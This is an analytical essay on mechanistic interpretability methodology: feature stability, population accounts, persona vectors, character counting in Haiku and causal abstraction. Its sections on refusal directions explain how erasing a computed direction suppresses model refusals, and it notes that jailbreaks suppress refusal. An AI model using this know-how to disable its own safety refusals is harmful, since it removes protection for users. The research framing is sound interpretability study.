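Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the subspaces they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated how this can happen with artificial data in which 20 features all lay in the same plane. Different autoencoders picked different directions within much the same subspace. In GPT-2, though, the unstable features effectively span about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer has, so it is less surprising that different runs share that subspace.

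The researchers also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable across runs, yet automatic labelling could still give features high scores. A feature's recurrence across runs is therefore better evidence that it reflects something the model has learned than a plausible label is. These results come from sparse autoencoders, mainly on GPT-2. The features of the cross-layer transcoder used on Haiku may be more or less stable.

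Defenders of features can reply that a decomposition need not be unique to be useful. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and would judge it by the discoveries it makes possible. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite an argument by Bhalla and others that some concepts have several dimensions, so several sets of features can describe them equally well.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that features are not unique, but draw the more cautious conclusion that the evidence doesn't settle which feature-level mechanism is correct. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same when the units change.

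The claim that Haiku reaches "Austin" by way of Texas doesn't depend on whether the network has one true decomposition. Researchers could train several transcoders from different starting values, find the features for Texas and California in each, and repeat the swap. If the model answered "Sacramento" every time, the Texas step would be well supported even if no single feature appeared in every transcoder. But a list of the exact features involved would differ between transcoders, so it would not meet Craver's "all and only" standard. A group of features, or the subspace they span, would be a better candidate for a component of the mechanism.

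## Explanation by population activity

If a subspace can be a component of a mechanism, an explanation of a model's behaviour may not need to mention individual neurons or features. Population-level accounts instead describe the joint activity of many units, such as activity along the refusal direction, and treat each unit as one of many contributors.

### Two views of the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about the brain. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington for his work on reflexes, is that neurons and their connections explain what a brain does. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, is that the explanation is a space of possible activity patterns and the brain's movement through it. Supporters of this second view accept that neurons produce the patterns, but think that neurons explain behaviour only indirectly,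 in the way that the arrangement of a window's molecules explains why the glass is brittle, and the brittleness explains why it breaks.

Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and has to judge which way most of them are drifting. In a Sherringtonian explanation, some neurons detect motion in each direction and others add up their signals until the total reaches a threshold. In a Hopfieldian explanation, the state of the whole population moves towards one choice or the other. In the relevant brain area, many neurons don't seem to add up evidence individually, but their combined activity does, which favours the Hopfieldian explanation.

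Hu and colleagues cite an experiment from 2013 to show that researchers can miss information by looking at neurons one at a time. The experiment used recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The monkeys had to recognise the sequence in some blocks of trials and recall it in others. The experimenters added noise to the data so that each neuron's average response was the same in both tasks. A classifier could still identify the task from the activity of the whole population, particularly late in the trial.

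This is possible because neurons can respond to combinations of object and task. For example, a neuron might fire for a cup in the recognition task and for a key in the recall task. Its average response is the same in both tasks, but we can identify the task by combining its activity with that of neurons that distinguish cups from keys.

Such mixed responses may be typical of early learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned which combinations of colour and shape led to a reward. At first, classifiers could recover the colour, the shape, whether the combination earned a reward, and even the shape's width, which never affected the reward. With training, information about colour, shape and width declined, while information about the rewarded combination did not. A population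 can carry information irrelevant to the task, so recovering information with a classifier doesn't show that the animal uses it.

### How to compute a direction

Population-level accounts of neural networks use several geometric objects. A direction is a straight line through the space of a layer's possible activity, and a subspace is a flat region that several directions span. A manifold can be curved, like a coil of wire in a room. A trajectory is the path activity takes over time or, in a language model, from layer to layer or token to token.

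Researchers usually find a direction in the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting one average from another. They call the result a difference of means. Here is an example with a layer of three units, two harmful requests and two harmless ones:

| Request | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Activity along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Harmless A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
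| Harmless B | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The harmful average is (5, 4, 1) and the harmless average is (2, 0, 1), so the difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The last column is the sum of each row's values weighted by r, for example 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. On unit 1 alone, Harmful A is closer to Harmless B than to Harmful B, but these weighted sums clearly separate the two kinds of request.

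To erase the direction from an activation x, a researcher computes

x′ = x − (x · r)r

This turns Harmful A into (0.16, −0.12, 1), whose activity along r is zero. She can also induce refusal by adding the original difference to a harmless request. Harmless A then becomes (4, 5, 2), with activity 6.4 along r, the same as Harmful A had before the change.

Harmless requests average 1.2, but erasing sets the activity to zero, a value that neither kind of request produces. This breaks the matching condition for interlevel experiments. Setting Harmful A's activity to 1.2 would be a fairer test of what happens when a request lacks the usual sign of harm.

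### Testing refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues computed their directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate for each layer at several token positions and kept the one that worked best. Erasing it suppressed refusal in a test on 100 harmful requests, and adding it caused refusal in a test on 100 harmless ones. The direction therefore passes versions of both the inhibition and the stimulation experiments.

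Any large enough change to a layer might affect refusal, an objection that *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) addresses in eight models. Words that made a model more likely to refuse were inserted into texts, and the average shift in the model's activity was used as the direction. Subtracting 1.5 times this shift reversed between 41 and 92% of the increase in refusal, depending on the model. Adding the same amount to the model's activity on the original texts raised the refusal score by 0.04 to 0.39.

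Random directions of the same size, at right angles to the real one, changed the score by at most 0.02. They had to be scaled up to 1.7 to 4.7 times that size to disturb the model's predictions on harmless text as much as the real direction did, and they still had less effect. In one model, even half the natural shift changed refusal by about 0.08 either way. These results are good evidence that the effect doesn't come from general damage or from pushing the model into an extreme state.

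These controls show that the direction is special compared with random ones, but not that it is the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

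Ablation gave a different result from steering. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated several kinds of safety refusal, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 types suppressed refusal much more broadly. Steering alone would have made refusal look more unified than it is, because steering along different directions can produce the same outcome.

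Even safety refusals may involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work by Wollschläger and others that found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. It also describes experiments by Zhao and others that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A probe for harmfulness could therefore classify the request correctly but mispredict what the model will do.

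A direction found in one language may not work in another either. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that the English refusal direction works well in Belarusian. But the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, is nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where the researchers extracted both, and has almost no effect on English refusals. The refusal signal in Bashkir peaks later, at around layers 35 to 40, so someone who looked only at layer 30 could easily conclude that the model had none.

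### Persona vectors

Researchers have used the same approach to find persona vectors, which are directions for broader traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the original method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, and that people use the vectors to steer and monitor models.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied when these directions form. The researchers used 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B, which are copies its developers saved throughout training. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they wrote 20 prompts and combined them with five ways of asking for the trait. Another model scored the responses, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait.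 They averaged the activity over the words of these responses, then subtracted the average for responses with the opposite trait.

They tested each vector by adding it to the model's activity and scoring how much more of the trait appeared, using ten continuations of each of 20 new, neutral prompts. Usable vectors emerged within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and they still worked on the chat model after all its later training. The traits developed at different rates, with the effect for evil levelling off early and humour barely emerging by the end.

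The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret the early and late vectors as the same persona at different stages of refinement. This is plausible, since the vectors changed gradually between checkpoints and the researchers ran controls with random and shuffled vectors. But an early vector could steer the model successfully without representing the same persona. Adding an early vector of length 10 moves the activity by about 3 along the final vector and by about 9.5 at right angles to it. The small shared component might produce the whole effect, or the perpendicular component might contribute by another route.

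The vector may also partly reflect the words in the responses rather than whatever led the model to write them, because the researchers average activity over responses that already show the trait. Steering on neutral prompts shows that the vector can produce the trait. Testing whether the model normally produces it this way would require removing the vector when an ordinary prompt elicits the trait.

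*PERSONA* (2026) reports that ten personality traits became steadily more pronounced as steering strength increased, up to a ceiling, according to three AI judges. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) proposes reading persona vectors as a map of what training has encouraged or suppressed, rather than as a set of sliders. Models express some traits readily, while others resist steering, and two traits can interfere with each other when steered together.

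Failing to extract a persona vector is weak evidence that a model can't express the trait. For some traits, the standard method found no vector because the model would not produce the examples the method needs, but a vector taken from a related version of the model worked on the original.

### Counting the characters in a line

A direction usually represents only one variable in a computation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains most of a computation in terms of population activity, namely how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters in the line so far. It then has to compare the count with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

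A linear probe predicted the character count from the activity after an early layer with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). When the researchers averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace captured 95% of the variation among them. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction, with larger counts further along.

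They tested this subspace by erasing it, which made the model's predictions much worse where the next token should be a line break but had little effect elsewhere. They then took a passage in which the current line had 42 characters and the next word needed ten more, too many to fit. They replaced the average activity for 42 with the average for another count, only within the six dimensions, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Because the inserted values came from real text, this experiment satisfies the matching condition better than most steering does.

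The curve also lets an attention head compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 in a line of 45 would give 1,890, while a count of 60 in a line of 100 would give 6,000, although the first line is nearly full and the second is not.

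The comparison works on a circle. Suppose each character adds two degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If the head first rotates every count forward by 10°, the count and width vectors line up when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. Several heads use different rotations, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

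Later layers of the model represent the space left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Such a boundary predicted the correct line breaks in real text with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* follows up this work in open models. It finds features that, like those in Haiku, respond most strongly at a particular position in the line and less on either side. Automatically generated labels for these features often miss their role in counting, so a researcher who relied on the labels could have overlooked the whole mechanism.

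### Whether a pattern can explain

Some philosophers doubt that describing a pattern of activity is enough to explain a behaviour. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed the mapping requirement, which holds that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the underlying mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations within that mechanism. A model that only predicts the data, as a barometer predicts a storm, does not meet this requirement.

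Defenders of dynamical and population accounts reply that the pattern of activity explains the behaviour, whichever units carry it. The activity of two samples of neurons from the same brain area may follow nearly the same trajectory. If so, listing the neurons in one sample seems to add little to the explanation.

The mapping requirement doesn't have to favour single neurons, because a variable can correspond to a population of them. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) discuss the problem of matching parts of the brain to the operations of thought. Theories of speech recognition had long held that listeners must divide speech into segments. Neuroscientists studying how the brain does this found it useful to ignore the detailed wiring and study the rhythms of groups of neurons.

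Both sides need a distinction already familiar from probes, between information that someone can decode and information that the system uses. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Mapping is too easy to achieve if any decodable quantity counts as a property of the mechanism. The probe for character count would then pass, since its output is a real property of the layer and corresponds to the count, but it gives the wrong account of how Haiku represents the number. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem when they first tried probing and patching without a feature graph. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. A variable in an explanation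 should correspond to something that later steps use, and showing that it does requires an intervention.

The same distinction lets us test the claim that the units don't matter. If only the pattern matters, changing the units' activity while preserving the pattern should not change the behaviour. The pattern can stay the same because changes in different units can cancel out in the weighted sum. *Which Words a Model Fears* reports a test of this kind, in which random directions changed the units' activity but not the activity along the model's own direction, and refusal hardly changed.

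Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are rarely close to any particular direction, so they are an easy test. The directions for other types of refusal are a harder test, because some are almost at right angles to each other and still cause refusals. The pattern that explains refusal must therefore be more complicated than one number, even if no particular unit is essential to it.

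The counting account meets the mapping requirement better than the refusal direction does. It has variables for the character count, the line width and the space left, and the weights of particular attention heads show how the model compares the count with the width to get the space left. Neither the refusal direction nor a persona vector has such links to earlier and later steps on its own. Persona vectors also represent traits, which are much harder to define than character counts.

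Trajectories raise the same issue. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to make a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity left its usual trajectory but soon returned. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Explaining the recovery requires knowing about the parts as well as the trajectory, because each half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

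## How accounts at different levels can be true together

In the mouse experiment, the trajectory and the two halves of the brain fit easily into one explanation. Accounts of refusal in terms of a direction, attention heads and learned features are harder to reconcile. If all three are right, it should be possible to show that they describe the same computation. But some researchers think a network has only one correct description, in which case at most one of the three can be fully right.

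### One correct decomposition or many

One review of open problems in interpretability describes the goal as "carving neural networks at their joints". Another refers to a network's "true, disentangled features". Williams and colleagues quote both phrases and object to the assumption behind them, that a network has one natural set of parts regardless of what one wants to explain about it.

The assumption that one way of dividing up a network is the true one has some basis. Training produces a single set of weights, and some ways of dividing up the network predict its behaviour far better than others. If one of them were best for every purpose, it would be reasonable to call it the true one.

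Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several overlapping models with different aims. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without having to decide which is the real subject. Similarly, the best decomposition for controlling a model's output may not be the best for detecting deception.

A pluralist can accept more than one account of a model's behaviour, but still needs a way to test whether those accounts are compatible. If one account implies that the model will still refuse after some intervention and another implies that it won't, at least one of them is wrong, even if it is useful elsewhere.

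### The charge of reductionism

Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers have mostly been working at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. Models often behave much the same after someone removes entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the components matters more than any one component. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons.

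They also doubt that a large model can be explained briefly. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what those weights do, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same thing. A short explanation will also tend to leave out rare cases, where safety problems often arise.

Williams and colleagues reply that the charge of reductionism rests on a misunderstanding of mechanistic explanation, which doesn't treat lower-level mechanisms as more important or more real than higher-level ones. This is a good answer to the philosophical charge, but it doesn't address the practical complaint that work on small parts has produced little of use. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

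The compression argument is weaker than it looks, because an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to describe the whole model. For example, the rule GPT-2 small uses to pick "Mary" fits in a sentence. Where the argument does work, it also counts against top-down explanations. A refusal direction is a very short description of a model, but the English one has almost nothing in common with the Bashkir one.

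### Whether there are levels at all

Some philosophers would drop the idea of levels altogether. Craver and William Bechtel's account of levels of mechanisms is probably the most careful one, but Eronen argues in *Levels of Organization* that even this account is fundamentally problematic. He would replace levels with two better-defined notions, scale (how big things are) and composition (what they are made of). Other critics deny that the world comes in levels and also prefer to talk about scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology*, no general definition of levels has won wide acceptance.

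It is easy to find components of a neural network that Craver's account of levels doesn't clearly rank. On his account, a thing is at a lower level than the mechanism it belongs to. An attention head and a transcoder feature are not parts of each other, so it is unclear whether they are at the same level.

Researchers can usually describe their findings just as clearly without the word "level". They can say that a head is part of a circuit, that the circuit contains 26 heads, and that they calculated a direction from the activity of thousands of units. These statements are about composition, scale and calculation. Researchers can also test whether two accounts are compatible without using the word, by asking whether two descriptions of the same network, in terms of different variables, imply the same outcome under an intervention.

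### Treating the level as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues take a position between the search for one decomposition and a choice based on usefulness. They think the right unit of explanation can differ from one behaviour to another, but that evidence should settle it in each case. They propose five principles:

1. **Treat the unit as a hypothesis.** After finding a neuron that responds to something, check whether the rest of the population carries the same information. After finding a pattern across a population, check whether a few neurons would be enough.
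2. **Separate what a network represents from what it uses.** This is the familiar caution about probes.
3. **Separate mattering from having a particular role.** An intervention can show that a component affects the behaviour without showing what the component does.
4. **Find out how the roles depend on one another.** A list of components and their roles is not yet a mechanism.
5. **Look for what stays the same.** Repeat the analysis under other conditions or in other networks, and then reconsider the original choice of unit.

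There is also a Principle 0, that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

Research on birdsong illustrates the third principle. Suddenly silencing one area of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers if experimenters destroy the area permanently. The sudden silencing upsets areas downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced area does. Ablating an attention head may likewise disrupt later layers and mislead researchers about what the head does.

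The fifth principle uses some results that would otherwise look like failures. Hu and colleagues suggest that when a circuit's heads change but its algorithm persists, or features vary but their subspace recurs, the algorithm or the subspace may be the better unit. They also allow that several units might each capture part of a mechanism. Researchers would then still have to show how the surviving accounts fit together, and the principles don't include a test for this.

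### What is left for the higher level to explain

According to an old argument, higher-level accounts can't be about causes at all. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that if lower-level events are enough to produce an effect, a higher-level state that depends entirely on them seems to contribute nothing further. The activity of a layer's units is enough to determine what the model does next, and the refusal direction is only a weighted sum of that activity. So the direction could cause a refusal only if the refusal had two complete causes at once, which is hard to believe. If this exclusion argument works, it also rules out the units as causes, because they depend on events in computer chips.

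Woodward holds that a higher-level variable explains an outcome when, given that variable's value, lower-level detail makes no further difference to the outcome. Philosophers call this conditional irrelevance. For example, a thermostat turns the heating off at 20 degrees, and at a given temperature it doesn't matter which air molecules are moving fastest.

On Woodward's theory, to be a cause is just to make a difference under interventions, so a variable that passes this test needs nothing more to count as a cause. This gives a response to Kim, who could object that passing the test shows only that the temperature is convenient to mention.

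A higher-level account can therefore fail. An account of refusal based on a single direction probably does, since directions almost at right angles to it can also cause refusals. An account based on a subspace that contains several such directions might succeed. Whether an account succeeds also depends on what it is meant to explain. The rest of a layer's activity might not affect *whether* a model refuses, but it almost certainly affects the exact words of the refusal.

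### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends conditional irrelevance from single variables to a whole explanation. It compares the network with a simpler causal model, usually an algorithm that a person can understand, to test whether the two respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer it as a common foundation for most of the field's methods, including patching, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders.

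Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). The definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) needs three things:

- For each variable X in H, there is a set Π_X of variables in L. No variable in L belongs to two of these sets, and some may belong to none.
- For each X, a function π_X turns the values of Π_X into a value of X. Together these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm.
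- A second map, ω, turns each intervention on those sets into an intervention on the algorithm.

Then H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and "Run" means working out the value of every variable. According to the equation, a researcher gets the same result whether she intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting values, or translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm.

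Networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of units. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates, and look for the variables in those coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network trained to detect whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. The obvious algorithm computes the relation within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no grouping of the network's units that fitted this algorithm, but it did fit after they rotated the coordinates of a layer.

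The main experimental test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that checks a prediction. A researcher takes the activity that supposedly holds some variable from a run on one input (the source), puts it into a run on another (the base), and uses the algorithm to predict the network's new output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the prediction is right. Millière and Buckner explain that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly at 100% accuracy and approximately below that.

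### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard illustration. A network receives three numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first computes s = a + b, stores s at some location, and then adds c.

The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which s is 9. If the location holds s, moving its activity from the source run into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. Suppose the researcher tries this and the network does output 12.

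The intervention has succeeded, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems. If the location instead held b + c and the network added a afterwards, the same swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. The results match because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two adds 6 to the total.

A source of (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two. Here s is still 9, so the hypothesis again predicts 12. But if the location holds b + c, the network outputs 1 + 14 = 15, and the hypothesis fails. This network would match the hypothesis for only 6.7% of all possible pairs of inputs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair.

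The example also shows how interchange interventions test for conditional irrelevance. Both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 equal 9. If the location holds only the sum of the first two numbers, then copying its activity into another run must have the same effect whether the activity comes from a run on (4, 5, 6) or one on (3, 6, 6).

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) combines several causal models because a single one may be only partly faithful to a real network. It considers five states that GPT-2 small might be in while adding three numbers: it may have added none of them yet, any one of the three pairs, or all three. For a harder task, Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every" and "no". A network built on BERT, an early language model from Google, reached 88% accuracy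 and partly matched an algorithm from logic that works phrase by phrase. An older type of network reached only 46% and showed no such structure.

An algorithm that matches a network only approximately can sometimes explain its behaviour better than one that matches it exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly. But the simpler algorithm without the exception lets us say that the network has misrepresented the two objects, which helps to explain why its answer is wrong.

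### When the mapping can be anything

The accuracy of an abstraction means little until we know what kind of alignment map produced it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task abstracts any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
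2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. At every layer, there is some pattern of activity that produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If a layer distinguishes every input, its activity contains the answer to any question about the input, though perhaps in scrambled form. If some pattern of activity produces each output, an intervention can always produce the output that the algorithm specifies. A complex enough map can match those answers to those patterns like a lookup table. The algorithm is then in the map, and the network could be computing its answers in a quite different way.

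Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object task. Their algorithm checks whether the sentence has the order "A and B ... A gave to" or "A and B ... B gave to", and picks B in the first case and A in the second. They trained a separate, reversible neural network as the alignment map.

The maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These untrained models could not do the task, so the maps could not have captured how they did it. The two smallest models never learned the task even with full training, yet the researchers could also align the algorithm with them, though less accurately.

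The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, while a non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect before, during and after this point. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that researchers should use only linear maps, but admit that they can't formally justify it.

Researchers face the non-linear representation dilemma when they choose which maps to allow between a network's internal states and a higher-level account of its behaviour. If they allow only linear maps, they will miss anything the network stores in a non-linear way. Small recurrent networks, for example, sometimes use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position in a sequence. But researchers who allow any map can find whatever they are looking for.

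### Replies and restrictions

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, which they see as a stronger version of arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle held that if we can match physical states with computational ones too freely, it becomes trivial to say that an object carries out a computation. Geiger and colleagues reply that a network may *implement* an algorithm in this thin sense without the algorithm *explaining* much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tried yet.

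Suppose a child can say whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If she does this by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, she should also be able to do it with arrows instead of faces. Likewise, if a language model has a general method for checking whether a price lies between two numbers, the method should work in Turkish lira as well as in dollars.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When they tested a non-linear map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited set of examples. Testing on new names, and checking that the method fails on an untrained model, would therefore catch many empty results. But the reply leaves the word "implement" with very little meaning, so it would be safer to avoid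 the word when reporting results.

Restricting the maps to linear ones also has some justification, because later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly. A linear map can pick out a subspace with several dimensions, so it can still handle Haiku's count of the characters in a line, even though the counts lie on a curve.

But linear maps can also mislead, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example about grammar. Suppose a layer records the gender of a sentence's subject on one axis, with −3 for masculine and 3 for feminine. A second axis records grammatical number, with negative values leading to "is" and positive values to "are". The model uses only the second axis to choose the verb. "The man" is at (−3, −1) and "the woman" is at (3, −1), with the same second value because both are singular.

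Suppose a researcher patches from "the woman" into "the man", but only along the diagonal between the two axes. The points differ by (6, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (3, 3). Adding it moves "the man" to (0, 2). The second value is now positive, so the model writes "are". It looks as if the model uses plural verbs for women, although gender plays no part in how it chooses verbs. The patch turned a difference in gender into a shift along the number axis. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

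They found such features in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1b, they could make the subject's gender appear to control the verb. Their second case, carrying the one in addition, is more worrying because it is easier to believe. Other researchers had proposed it as a plausible step in how a model adds. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so patching "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a map that made such patches work well.

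The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had picked out. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add without the two dimensions from the map. But networks can compensate for missing parts, so the researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add.

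One suggested way to spot a parasite is to compare where ordinary prompts lie with what happens when an intervention moves them. With a genuine feature of number, singular prompts already lie in the region where the model writes singular verbs, whereas with a parasite, one direction separates the prompts and a different one changes the output. High accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. Many researchers allow only rotations, but this offers only partial protection, since a similar theorem holds for them under stricter assumptions.

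*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines how much a good mapping can change and still work. It considers abstractions in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a block of several learned coordinates. In the adding network, one block might hold s and another c. The mapping still works if researchers change the coordinates inside a block or move them around, as long as they keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable.

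Mixing the blocks, by contrast, can turn an intervention that fixes a variable at a value into one that does not. Suppose someone describes the same network using t = s + c in place of s. No information is lost, because s = t − c. But "set s to 9" becomes "set t to 9 + c", so the value given to t depends on c. Zaghw and colleagues prove that changes within blocks, together with such rearrangements, are the largest class of changes guaranteed to preserve every abstraction of this kind. Other changes may still preserve a particular abstraction.

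This gives some support to treating a subspace, rather than the individual features inside it, as the component of a mechanism. Two autoencoders can divide the same subspace differently and still be compatible with the same account of its causal role. However, the theorem takes the blocks as given, so it can't show that a researcher has chosen the right ones.

### What agreement between accounts requires

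These results suggest three conditions for saying that two accounts of a network agree.

The accounts must explain the same phenomenon, which means the same model, the same range of prompts and the same measure of the output. Accounts of refusal often don't, because some explain the probability of a reply and others explain whether the model refuses.

The variables of the two accounts must also be linked by a fixed mapping. Researchers should state this mapping before the test, including the layer and token position, and say what kinds of mapping they were willing to consider. If they can keep adjusting the mapping until the accounts fit, the fit shows little.

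Finally, the accounts must make matching, correct predictions about new interventions. The results of those interventions should be ones that could have turned out differently, as with (4, 5, 9) but not (4, 5, 6). Agreement that follows from a definition, such as a direction's activity changing when its units do, doesn't count.

Suppose one researcher explains a model's refusals by a few attention heads, and another by a direction in a later layer. They agree that the heads affect refusals by changing the activity along that direction. On a new set of requests, patching the heads raises the activity from 1.2 to 3. If both are right, setting the activity to 3 directly should affect refusals just as much, and patching the heads while holding the activity at 1.2 should have no effect on refusals. If patching the heads still causes refusals with the activity held at 1.2, the heads must also work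 by another route, and the direction is at best part of the explanation.

Cheng and colleagues came fairly close to this when they traced the effect of a refusal vector through a model's connections. But they started with a vector they had added themselves, so they showed how steering produces a refusal and not how a harmful request does. Gurnee and colleagues did better with their account of line breaks in Haiku, because they tested an explicit mapping by swapping one character count for another.

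## What an intervention at one level changes at the others

Researchers can test whether accounts agree by patching some heads while holding a direction fixed, but this assumes they can change one thing at a time, which is rarely possible in a network. Suppose someone steers a layer by adding 5 units along the direction for refusing dangerous requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, most pairs of refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so activity along the other refusal directions would typically rise by 2 to 3 units as well. Many learned features would also change, and every later component that reads from the layer would receive a different input. If the model then refuses, the steered direction may not be what caused the refusal.

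Later layers may also undo part of the change. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five families, each layer tended to add a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's contribution between zero and double its normal size, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. They suggest this is why steering sometimes requires up to ten times a feature's normal maximum, but they did not test this on steering vectors.

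A researcher can attribute an effect to the part she names if real prompts produce the state she puts it in, she has accounted for how the rest of the network responds, and the effect travels by a route the model normally uses. She needs a further test to show what information the part carries.

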